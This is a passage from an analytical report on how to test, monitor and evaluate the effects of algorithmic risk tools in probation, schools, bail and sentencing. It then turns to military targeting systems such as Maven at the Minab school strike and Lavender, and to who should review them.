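The government defended the delay in its answers to a member of parliament, published as Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), saying that a pause affected many officers' daily work and that the service needed time to prepare new procedures. That is a real difficulty, but the service could have prepared a fallback before it launched the tool. It eventually chose a simple one, described in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes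 bij de reclassering* (2026), in which officers would make their own structured assessment, with safeguards such as a check by a second colleague.

No single person or body was responsible for the tool, and decisions about it went to the directors of all three organisations. An organisation can avoid this by naming someone who may suspend the model immediately and requiring a wider group to approve its return to use. The named person's budget or promotion should not depend on the model's success.

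A correct finding may also lead to no action. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, but the service took no steps to measure discrimination in the next five years. The Dutch benefits agency uses another model to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. The national Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that fraud investigators could see the notes from the agency's conversations with these parents. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency was still using the model in December 2026.

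### Retesting and reopening cases

An update can introduce new faults, so testers should keep a fixed set of cases with known correct scores and run it after every change. OxRec's formula was public, so a tester could have worked out the correct scores by hand. Two invented people, one detained and one not, would probably have been enough to expose the swap. The ministry says the service will verify the whole program before using the tool again. A corrected model may also flag different people, and a short silent trial can show how that will change staff's workload.

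Past decisions are harder to put right. Struijs and Van Bruggen record the government's position that nobody can establish whether the faults changed officers' advice, because human judgement cannot be reconstructed. This is true of any one case, but reviewers could estimate the average effect by comparing advice about similar people before and after the autumn correction.

The service can also reassess people who are still affected without knowing what an officer would have advised in 2021. If the old answers are still on file, it can recalculate the scores, list the people whose category changes and ask an officer who has not seen the old scores to reassess them. It could start with people whose risk was rated too high and who are still in prison or under supervision. At the simulated rate of 6.7%, about 2,900 assessments a year would have been too high. Reopening cases to treat people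 more harshly is much harder to justify, since those people did nothing to cause the error. In medicine, patients whose risk was rated too low would often come first, because they may still need treatment.

### Algorithmovigilance

Algorithmovigilance is the organised tracking of how algorithms perform and what harm they do while in use. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) bases it on the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. As well as accuracy, algorithmovigilance covers complaints, safety incidents, changes in how staff work and the exclusion of certain groups.

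The main advantage of a shared incident-reporting system is that many organisations can pool their reports. Suppose a model causes a particular harm once in 10,000 uses. A hospital that uses it 2,000 times a year would see one case every five years on average, and would probably treat it as bad luck. A hundred such hospitals would together see about 20 cases a year. Pooling reports is harder for models than for medicines because hospitals may use different versions or thresholds, so each report has to state the version and threshold used.

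Voluntary reports will miss many cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays* notes that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. A patient or defendant may not know that a model was involved. Regular audits are therefore still necessary. They also show how often a harm occurs, which can't be determined from reports alone.

Little research has examined how well any of this works. In July 2026, El Arab and colleagues published a review of studies of clinical AI after development. They screened 628 records and found only 18 eligible studies. Some of these were silent trials, simulations or tests before launch, so fewer than 18 followed a model in live use. Most of the 18 studies came from rich countries, and many were in radiology. The review covered only peer-reviewed work in English, so it would have missed hospitals' internal reports.

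Some organisations also begin monitoring late. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that started developing its own algorithms in 2019 but did not monitor them in earnest until spring 2024. El Arab and colleagues found no prospective trials that tested whether monitoring improves patients' outcomes.

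## Measuring the model's effect on people when there was no trial

Many organisations adopt a model without a trial, and an impact reviewer may arrive years later, when everyone is already using it. She can use monitoring to check whether the scores are still accurate. To learn whether the model has helped or harmed people, she has to estimate what would have happened to the same people without it. This is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it directly. In the Dane County trial, it could be estimated from the cases heard without the tool. Without a trial, the reviewer has to find another comparison group.

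Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction can mislead, because other things may have changed at the same time. Suppose a school district starts using a model to find students at risk of dropping out, and its graduation rate rises from 80% to 85%. The district credits the model with the 5-point rise. Over the same period, the rate in a neighbouring district without a model rose from 82% to 86% because the state had made the final exams easier. If the first district would also have gained 4 points without the model, the model added only 1.

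### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Wisconsin's education department ran a model called the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated it using the records of about 215,000 students. The system used more than 40 facts, including test scores and family income, to predict each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It rated the student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk students. This gap is weak evidence of whether the rating helped anyone, because the students rated high-risk were already struggling.

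Students close to a cut-off allow a fairer comparison. The system rated a student with a predicted chance of 75.4% as high-risk and one with 75.6% as moderate-risk. The two students are nearly identical, but the state advised schools to attend to the first before the second. A regression discontinuity design uses this abrupt change. The reviewer keeps only the cases in a narrow band around the cut-off, fits a line relating the outcome to the score on each side, and extends both lines to the cut-off. The gap between the lines at that point estimates the effect of the rating:

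outcome = *a* + *τ* × flag + *b* × distance + *c* × distance × flag

Here "flag" is 1 for cases on the flagged side and 0 for the others, "distance" is how far the score lies from the cut-off, and *τ* is the gap.

The key assumption is that nothing else affecting the outcome changes abruptly at the cut-off. It fails if staff adjust scores to push people across, or if another programme uses the same cut-off. To check, the reviewer looks for an unusual number of cases just to one side of the cut-off. She also repeats the comparison with facts the rating cannot have changed, such as age or earlier grades, which should show no gap. In Wisconsin the state calculated the scores centrally, so schools had little opportunity to adjust them.

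Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students within about one percentage point of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They estimate that being rated high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero. A study with this margin of error could reliably detect only effects of nearly 10 points or more. Detecting an effect of 4.8 points would have required about 7,700 students that close to the cut-off. A wider band would have included more students, but they would have been less alike.

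Even a precise estimate would have measured only the effect of receiving one rating rather than the other, not the effect of having the system. The comparison would understate the system's benefit if schools also helped moderate-risk students, but it could also overstate the benefit. Suppose a counsellor with fixed hours moves time from students just above the cut-off to students just below it, which lowers the first group's graduation rate by 2.4 points and raises the second's by 2.4. The gap would be 4.8 points, even though no more students would graduate overall.

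### Comparing groups before and after adoption

The example of the two school districts suggests a second method. The reviewer measures the change in a group that adopted the model and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not:

effect = (85 − 80) − (86 − 82) = 1 percentage point

This is a difference-in-differences comparison. It allows the two groups to start at different levels but assumes that, without the model, both would have changed by the same amount. The reviewer can check whether the groups moved in parallel for several years beforehand. Even if they did, their trends could have diverged later for reasons unrelated to the model, so she must also look for other changes that affected only one group. With a sample of 1,000 students per district in each year, chance alone could also move the estimate by more than 4 points either way.

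Virginia adopted a risk score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25% from jail or prison. If someone scored below the cut-off, the judge received a form with a ticked box recommending "alternative punishment", but could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac used both methods to evaluate the score in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019).

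In the study, people who narrowly missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly qualified, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Age, race, earlier convictions and the sentence suggested by the state's guidelines did not jump at the cut-off, which supports the comparison. Judges, or the prosecutors who negotiated pleas, were therefore paying attention to the form.

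Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible defendants with people whose offence or record made them ineligible, in the two years before and after adoption. Overall, the score changed neither the share of eligible people who went to jail or prison nor the average sentence. This is compatible with the gap at the cut-off, which doesn't show whether sentences fell on one side or rose on the other. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the highest fifth. Judges apparently treated a missing tick as a reason to be stricter, although the state had meant the form only to encourage leniency.

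If this exchange had put more dangerous people in prison, reoffending should have fallen. The main estimate shows a rise of about one point in new felony convictions within three years. Most of the 15 variations the researchers tried showed no significant change, and a few suggested a fall in new charges over five to seven years. The published version, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

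The comparison would have been misleading if prosecutors had started charging people differently to make them eligible or ineligible. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the number of eligible cases when the score was introduced. Trends were also similar before then, and other comparison groups gave similar results.

Virginia had introduced another score a year earlier for people convicted of sexual offences. It could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range. Yet among people convicted of rape, the share who went to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Reviewers who compared only people just above and just below the cut-off would have concluded that the score lengthened sentences, because those just above it received sentences about 34% longer.

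### When the check at the threshold fails

Kentucky judges already received a risk rating when a new law in June 2011 added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the points behind the rating. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, the top of the moderate range. If he also could not prove that he had enough money to live on, he scored 14, which made him high-risk, and the judge received no recommendation.

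Albright studied about 131,000 of these bail decisions. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. But the check for other differences at the cut-off failed. The share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction jumped from around 40% to 60% there, and the word the judge heard changed from "moderate" to "high". Either change could have made judges stricter even without a recommendation.

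Albright solved this by also measuring the gap before the law, when the same jump in felony convictions and the same change of wording were already present. The gap was then 6.5 points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points as the estimated effect of the recommendation, assuming that convictions and wording influenced judges equally before and after the law.

That assumption was also doubtful, because the law required judges to consider the rating, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by looking at the lower cut-off, between low and moderate risk, where the wording changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). New use of the rating could therefore account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2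 points. This leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, which is large given that only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail.

Comparing all low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, before and after the law, gives a larger effect of about 15 points. This comparison covers many more defendants, but its result includes any effect of making the rating compulsory. The data also begin less than three months before the law, so they cover only a short period for checking earlier trends.

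The size of the benefit depends heavily on what the reviewer counts. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 points in the first months. But many defendants who have to post bail pay it and go home. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. That share would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

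### Using strict and lenient decision-makers

The third method is useful when a reviewer knows that a model changed decisions but not what those decisions did to people. It requires an office that assigns cases to staff more or less at random. Suppose a court has a strict judge who detains 40% of defendants and a lenient one who detains 20%. A year later, 26% of the strict judge's defendants have lost their jobs, compared with 20% of the lenient judge's. Because the two groups were alike at the start, the reviewer can attribute the difference to the judges:

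effect of detention = (26% − 20%) / (40% − 20%) = 30 percentage points

Among people whose detention depended on which judge they got, detention caused 30 in every 100 to lose their jobs. If an adoption comparison shows that a model reduced detention by 5 people in every 100, the model probably prevented about 1.5 job losses per 100 defendants. This estimate also assumes that the people the model kept out of jail resemble those the two judges disagree about.

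Besides random assignment, the method requires that the judge affect people's jobs only through detention. A strict judge who also ordered daytime check-ins that made people miss work would violate this requirement. The strict judge should also detain everyone the lenient one would. To check that assignment was random, the reviewer compares the age, charges and records of the two judges' defendants. She can also look at minor cases, in which both judges release nearly everyone. If the strict judge's defendants still lose more jobs in these cases, something other than detention is responsible.

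A reviewer can also compare staff who rely on the score with staff who ignore it. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac repeated their adoption comparison for the judges who responded most strongly at the cut-off. Reoffending still didn't fall, but Black defendants became about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to white defendants. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of judges who draw cases from the same pool, because many Virginia judges were the only judge in their county and differences between counties could explain part of the result. The 4-point change was also only marginally significant.

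### Accurate scores that change little

Wisconsin's scores ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80, but a ranking helps students only if schools then do something useful for them. The state told schools which students to consider first. It gave them no set guidance on what to do for those students and did not systematically record what schools did, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether tutoring failed to help high-risk students or whether they never received any.

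Schools may also have learned little from the scores. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model only on facts about schools and districts, and another that also used facts about each student. Of the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 68% of those picked by the first model graduated on time, compared with 61% of those picked by the second. The researchers argue that the difference doesn't matter, because help that adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating would add 5 points in either group. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level data also offers a more practical way to improve results, because a state can fund smaller classes for a school but not for a single student.

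The argument depends on how the help works. If it prevented a fixed share of dropouts instead, targeting by individual score would prevent about a fifth more of them than targeting by school, because 39 of every 100 students selected would fail to graduate on time, compared with 32. School-level targeting would also miss struggling students in successful schools. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to places whose people and geography may be very different from Wisconsin's, such as New York City.

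Staff may also know whom to help even without a score. Lee and colleagues describe a trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that advisers had plausibly chosen about two thirds of their interventions using information from outside the algorithm.

Stevenson and Doleac's analysis, again using the cut-off, suggests that jail or prison in Virginia reduced a person's reoffending for up to seven years. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for alternative punishment, and they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare people under 23 than older people with the same score. Since young people reoffend most, this leniency limited how much crime the score could prevent.

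Other judges use a score when it suits them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compares bail decisions at different times in the electoral cycle. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct before trial barely changed. A reviewer who collected data in an election year would overestimate how much the tool normally influences judges.

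### What outcome records leave out

A threshold comparison measures the effect only for people near the threshold. The Wisconsin estimate is for students with a predicted chance of about 75%, and the effect on a student with a 30% chance could be much larger or zero. Adoption comparisons cover everyone, but they average together people the model helped and people it harmed.

None of the methods can show whether the aim was right. Virginia's score added 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for having been in jail or prison five or more times. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation of judges always following the score, people under 23 became 15 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to older people. The actual increase was 4 percentage points. People who want sentences to prevent as much crime as possible will see the judges' leniency as a fault in the system, while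 those who think young people are less to blame will see it as a necessary correction.

Good measurements can make such a choice clearer. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge. The programme reduced the total time they spent in jail by 43% and raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant change in new arrests. A county still has to decide whether that reduction in jail time is worth the additional missed hearings.

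Some harms don't appear in the data. Wisconsin recorded who graduated, but not how a high-risk rating affected a student's confidence or what teachers expected of them. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a Black former student says the system makes students of colour feel "separated". Another, who thinks her schools probably saw her as high-risk, objects that the rating labels children before they have had a chance. A few interviews can't show how common these reactions were, or whether teachers treated anyone differently, but reviewers can use them to decide what to check, such as whether students just below the cut-off ended up in less demanding classes than students just above it.

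Interviews can also explain puzzling results. Sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced a score meant to lengthen them. Judges there told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gives them a second opinion to point to if someone they release reoffends, much as Albright argues about bail recommendations. That could explain the shorter sentences, though the researchers could not test this directly.

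Complaints are similarly useful, particularly for finding wrong records and help that never arrived. But people who complain are rarely typical. Reviewers can reduce this problem by also interviewing people chosen at random from both sides of the cut-off and asking them all the same questions. In Wisconsin, asking students and their counsellors what help each student had received would have started to fill the gap in the state's records.

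## Testing and reviewing military targeting models

Armed forces that use a model to choose targets often never learn whether the people they attacked were fighters, whereas reviewers in Wisconsin knew which students had graduated. A wrong recommendation can also kill people before anyone reviews it. Many of the methods that courts and hospitals use are therefore hard to apply in war.

### What the system does and who works around it

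A targeting decision-support system combines intelligence about people, vehicles and buildings, and helps staff decide which to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. The system first builds a picture of the situation from sources such as satellite images, radar and intercepted calls, then generates and ranks possible actions. If the first stage wrongly records a building as a barracks, the second will rank an attack on it as an attack on a barracks.

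Developers, often at a private company, write the software. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers examine proposed targets, a commander approves the strike, and other analysts assess the result. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) add a group that most accounts leave out, the integrators who fit the system into an existing organisation. They tell developers how staff will use it, make sure users understand what the screen shows, and plan for shutting it down. In this report's terms, they are partly pre-deployment testers, but their work continues once the system is in use.

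Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, but the role is much the same in targeting. They show why it matters with an example from codebreaking. In 1942 Japanese forces reused codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers work out that they planned to attack Midway. The code was sound but failed because of how people used it. AI advice is harder to check than a code, because an enemy who breaks a code eventually acts on what they read, while nobody can observe how a war would have gone without the advice.

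### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of what the public knows about the role of AI comes from unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation, whose accounts appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

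The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that there were play markings on the ground in 2018. An analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore still listed as a military facility when it was entered into Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs. Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had once taken staff hours, and Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

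The officials said some staff at Central Command, which conducted the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because the software may have done everything the contract required while its users relied on it for a check the contract didn't cover.

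An integrator's job is to find this kind of mismatch. Integrators could have given planners a practice file that combined an old "military" label with recent images of a playground, then checked whether the software or anyone using it flagged the conflict. This test would not have required a real target or knowledge of how the model worked.

### Does weapons law cover the software?

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Müller and colleagues think this duty arguably extends to AI systems that advise on going to war.

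The argument against including decision-support software in legal weapons reviews is that it injures nobody and, like a map, a target list is not a weapon. A commander still chooses the target, and lawyers have already reviewed the missile. The argument for including it is that a precise missile does not protect civilians if the target list is wrong. An army that starts choosing most of its targets from a model's recommendations, even while using the same missiles as before, has also plausibly adopted a new "method" of warfare.

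The second argument is stronger for software that nominates targets than for software that only stores reports. But even states that accept the duty will find it hard to carry out. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody can fully predict how some AI systems will behave, so reviewers cannot say conclusively whether using them would be unlawful. A useful review would have to specify the version, the threshold, the region and the checks that staff must make, and reviewers would have to repeat it whenever any of these changed. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule.

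### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. In its summary, the department requires a weapon to have shown that it performs reliably "under realistic conditions". Gallego (2026), a US senator writing to the defence secretary, describes further safeguards that require weapons to work as intended, stay within set geographical limits, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation.

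These rules would suit a targeting model well, but they apply to weapon systems and may not cover software that only recommends targets to a planner. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, identifies a regulatory gap for AI used to develop targets. In the letter, Gallego asks how the next version will prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations.

It is also hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report stating that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior-level review in the 2012 version of the rules. Reviews may have taken place in secret, but outsiders cannot check. The capacity for independent testing has also shrunk. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) reports that a memorandum ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30 and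 end its contractor support.

The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* reports that officials were still working on the update later that month. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and for standard testing methods, which agencies will publish only "where appropriate". Gallego worries that a quick revision will shorten testing. An annual review could help if officials use it to add tests for newer models, but they could equally use it to remove tests.

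### Exercises under time pressure

Exercises let testers study the model and its users together without risking lives. DiNapoli mentions a US Air Force exercise that paired people with AI in an "accelerated kill chain" to measure how the software could support their decisions. Testers can easily measure speed in such an exercise, but measuring whether people still notice bad targets when they work faster is harder and more important.

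Testers can find out whether more time helps planners catch the software's errors by planting errors in practice files. Suppose 5% of the files describe a protected site that the software has labelled as military, and the testers randomly give some planners five minutes per file and others 30 seconds. If planners catch 80% of the errors with more time and 60% with less, the earlier formula for comparing two rates shows that each group needs about 80 planted errors, and therefore 1,600 files. A group of 20 planners with five minutes per file would need about seven hours to review them. The testers would need somewhat more files because each planner's results tend to be alike, but an army could still complete the exercise within days.

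Testers should include errors only rarely, because planners who find one in every third file will start looking for them. They should also include files on which the software is right but the evidence looks odd, or they will reward people for rejecting everything. Even a good exercise cannot reproduce fear, exhaustion or an order to hit 1,000 targets in a day, so it probably overestimates how many errors people would catch in combat.

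### Why civilian trials do not transfer easily

It is much harder for a tester to establish whether a person is a fighter than what a building is, which the tester can usually learn by looking at it or asking people nearby. Fighters may wear ordinary clothes, and someone who appears in a fighter's phone records may be a relative or a plumber. A person killed after being labelled a fighter cannot contest the label, and if the army does not kill him, it may never learn whether the label was right.

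Testers may use people whose status they already know, such as captured fighters and known civilians. This can make a model look far better than it is. Suppose a model catches 90% of fighters and clears 99% of civilians. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 99% of its flags would be right. In a city of one million adults, of whom 2% are fighters, it would flag 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so about 35% of the people it flagged would be civilians. Even this estimate is optimistic, because civilians who live near fighters are harder to clear than those in a test set.

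Conditions also change more in war than in a court. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They warn that developers who keep adjusting a model to do well at one test site can make it worse elsewhere, even in places covered by its training data. The enemy also adapts deliberately. Fighters who suspect that a model tracks their phones can swap them, and the model may then follow a phone to a civilian. Gallego raises the worse possibility that an adversary might trick a system into harming civilians in an allied country so that US forces lose their bases there.

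An army could run a targeting model in a silent trial on live intelligence, where its output doesn't influence decisions, and have analysts investigate a random sample of cases. This would measure the model's agreement with careful analysts, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth but much better than none. A more direct test, striking people at random to learn whether the model was right about them, would be unethical. In exercises, where the testers wrote the cases and know the answers, an army could also randomise whether planners see the model's recommendation.

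### Lavender's reported accuracy

The best-known account of an accuracy check on a targeting model comes from an April 2024 investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system, by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. According to the report, the army approved sweeping use of the lists after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

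The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The army has not published the sample check or the records of individual approvals, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

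If the officers' account is right, a random sample was a sensible way to estimate how many people the model had wrongly flagged. With 300 people in the sample and 90% correct, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000 people flagged. These are not estimates of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The sample also cannot reliably measure affiliation if the staff who checked it used the same intelligence as the model. Affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

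The test result was a reason to check each person more carefully. Confirming that a target was male could remove women marked by mistake but not wrongly marked men. Thirty analysts could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 files in about 26 eight-hour days. Ten minutes might not have been enough to establish anyone's status, but the number of names alone probably did not make 20-second checks necessary.

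### What reviewers look for after a strike

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment, using images and other intelligence to judge what the weapon destroyed, whether the target can still function and whether to attack again. They do not ordinarily ask whether the site should have been a target. By this measure, the Minab strike could have counted as a success, since the missiles destroyed the building on the target list.

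A civilian-harm investigation has to establish who died and why the attackers thought the target was lawful. Investigators can compare the target file with images from before the strike, interview witnesses and check hospital records. To review a model, they also need to know which version was used, what data it received, what it recommended and how long each person spent on the recommendation. Without this information, they may be able to show that an old label was wrong, but not whether the software made anyone less likely to question it.

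Investigations often begin only after someone outside the military complains. Until then, the military may count the people it killed as valid targets because it had targeted them. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. The military first defended the strike, and admitted the mistake only after journalists had investigated the victims.

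Presuming that people killed were fighters unless evidence shows otherwise makes a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose an army kills 1,000 people whom a model had marked as fighters, and 200 were in fact civilians. If outside reports lead investigators to identify 40 of the 200, the army's records will show that 96% of the targets were valid, although the true figure is 80%. If developers train a new model on those records, they will give it 160 civilians as examples of fighters, and it will be more likely to flag people like them.

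A better review would sample strikes at random, including those that nobody complained about, and allow "unknown" as an answer. Suppose investigators examine 100 targets and confirm 60 fighters and 15 civilians, leaving 25 unresolved. Between 60% and 85% of the targets were fighters. Counting the unresolved 25 as fighters would hide that uncertainty. In places that investigators can't reach, the range may be too wide to support any claim about accuracy.

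### The inquiries into Minab

The Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike began in March 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that it remained unpublished on 23 October. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said then that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is likely, but it is his opinion and not a finding of the investigation.

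A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not taken every practical step to check whether the school was a military target, and judged that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The report is not binding. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has declined to comment on the findings.

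No published official inquiry has established how much Maven contributed. The officials blamed a combination of failures, including outdated intelligence, rushed planning and overreliance on AI. They also pointed to cuts in civilian harm prevention teams, which left Central Command with one specialist instead of ten. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine, and nobody knows whether one would have caught the error.

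A person familiar with the work said Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. This is useful if someone also measures how many bad files the checks miss. Otherwise, planners may rely on Maven even more than before because they now have some reason to.

### Davidovic's purposes, types and targets

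Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that policies asking for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" are too vague to act on. She distinguishes between the purposes of human involvement, which she had earlier divided into five, its types and its targets. Her "targets" are the things a policy is meant to govern, not military targets. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), these distinctions should help organisations decide where to place people, what information they need and which oversight structures suit the aim.

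Applied to a system like Maven, the three headings might produce the following roles. The entries are illustrations, not Davidovic's own categories.

| Purpose | Type of involvement | What the person examines or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a wrong record before a strike | Compare it with current evidence | One proposed target |
| Learn how often recommendations are wrong | Run tests with known answers | The model and its users |
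| Make someone answerable for an attack | Give or refuse approval | The strike |
| Prevent the same error from recurring | Investigate and correct records | Past strikes and the database |

At Minab, a rule requiring a human to approve each strike could have satisfied the third row of the table while leaving the first undone. A commander can be answerable for an attack without knowing the model's error rate. Testing cannot simply replace approval either, because a tester who measures that rate may not be answerable for a particular attack.

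### Could testing justify less judgement at the moment of a strike?

The case for relying more on testing is that a hurried person can check very little. A planner with 20 seconds cannot investigate a target, and sees too few outcomes to notice that one in ten recommendations is wrong. If exercises showed that a model made fewer mistakes alone than with a hurried planner, keeping the planner would lead to more deaths. Speed matters too, since a slow defence may fail to stop incoming missiles. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it, and warns that future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. In Baum and Laux's terms, this would turn the human from a gate into a switch. The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

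DiNapoli thinks such assurances explain little, because whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only monitors it if it covers speed alone. He also argues that focusing on the loop obscures the people who act earlier. However, he wants meaningful control at several stages, which is a reason to strengthen testing but not necessarily to remove the final check.

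The main objection is that testing measures how a system performs across cases like those in the test, not whether a particular building is still a barracks. Tests could have found that Maven did not warn about old labels, but only someone who examined the Minab file could have found that its label was wrong. Davidovic's objection, that judgement made too far from the outcome no longer serves responsibility, would remain even if the error rate were low.

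The Minab strike shows that human approval is a weak safeguard when reviewers lack time or current evidence. Supporters of automation can point out that many people handled the file and none stopped the strike. But a proper check might have stopped it, because the play markings were visible from space.

Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one military system may not apply to another, and this seems true of testing too. Testers can fire many practice missiles at a defensive system and check each time whether it responded correctly. They have no comparable way to test whether a model can tell a militant from a civilian neighbour. Test evidence could therefore justify less human judgement in missile defence long before it could in identifying militants.

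Governments that want to rely on testing would also have to commit to it. In UN negotiations in September 2026, the United States and Russia had a draft rule removed that required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that they also had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from the requirements for how such weapons operate, so the draft no longer includes the final human check or the standard that testers would have had to apply in its place.

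## Who should test and review, and what the law requires

A person suited to testing and reviewing a model understands it, has access to it and its records, gains nothing from a good result, and can either stop the model or persuade someone who can. No candidate meets all of these conditions.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Knows the model best, but not the local cases or staff | Full access to the model, little to outcomes | Low, because it sells the model | Can withdraw it, but rarely wants to |
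| Deploying agency | Knows the cases and staff, often weak on statistics | Files, overrides and outcomes, but not always the code | Low, because it chose the model | Full |
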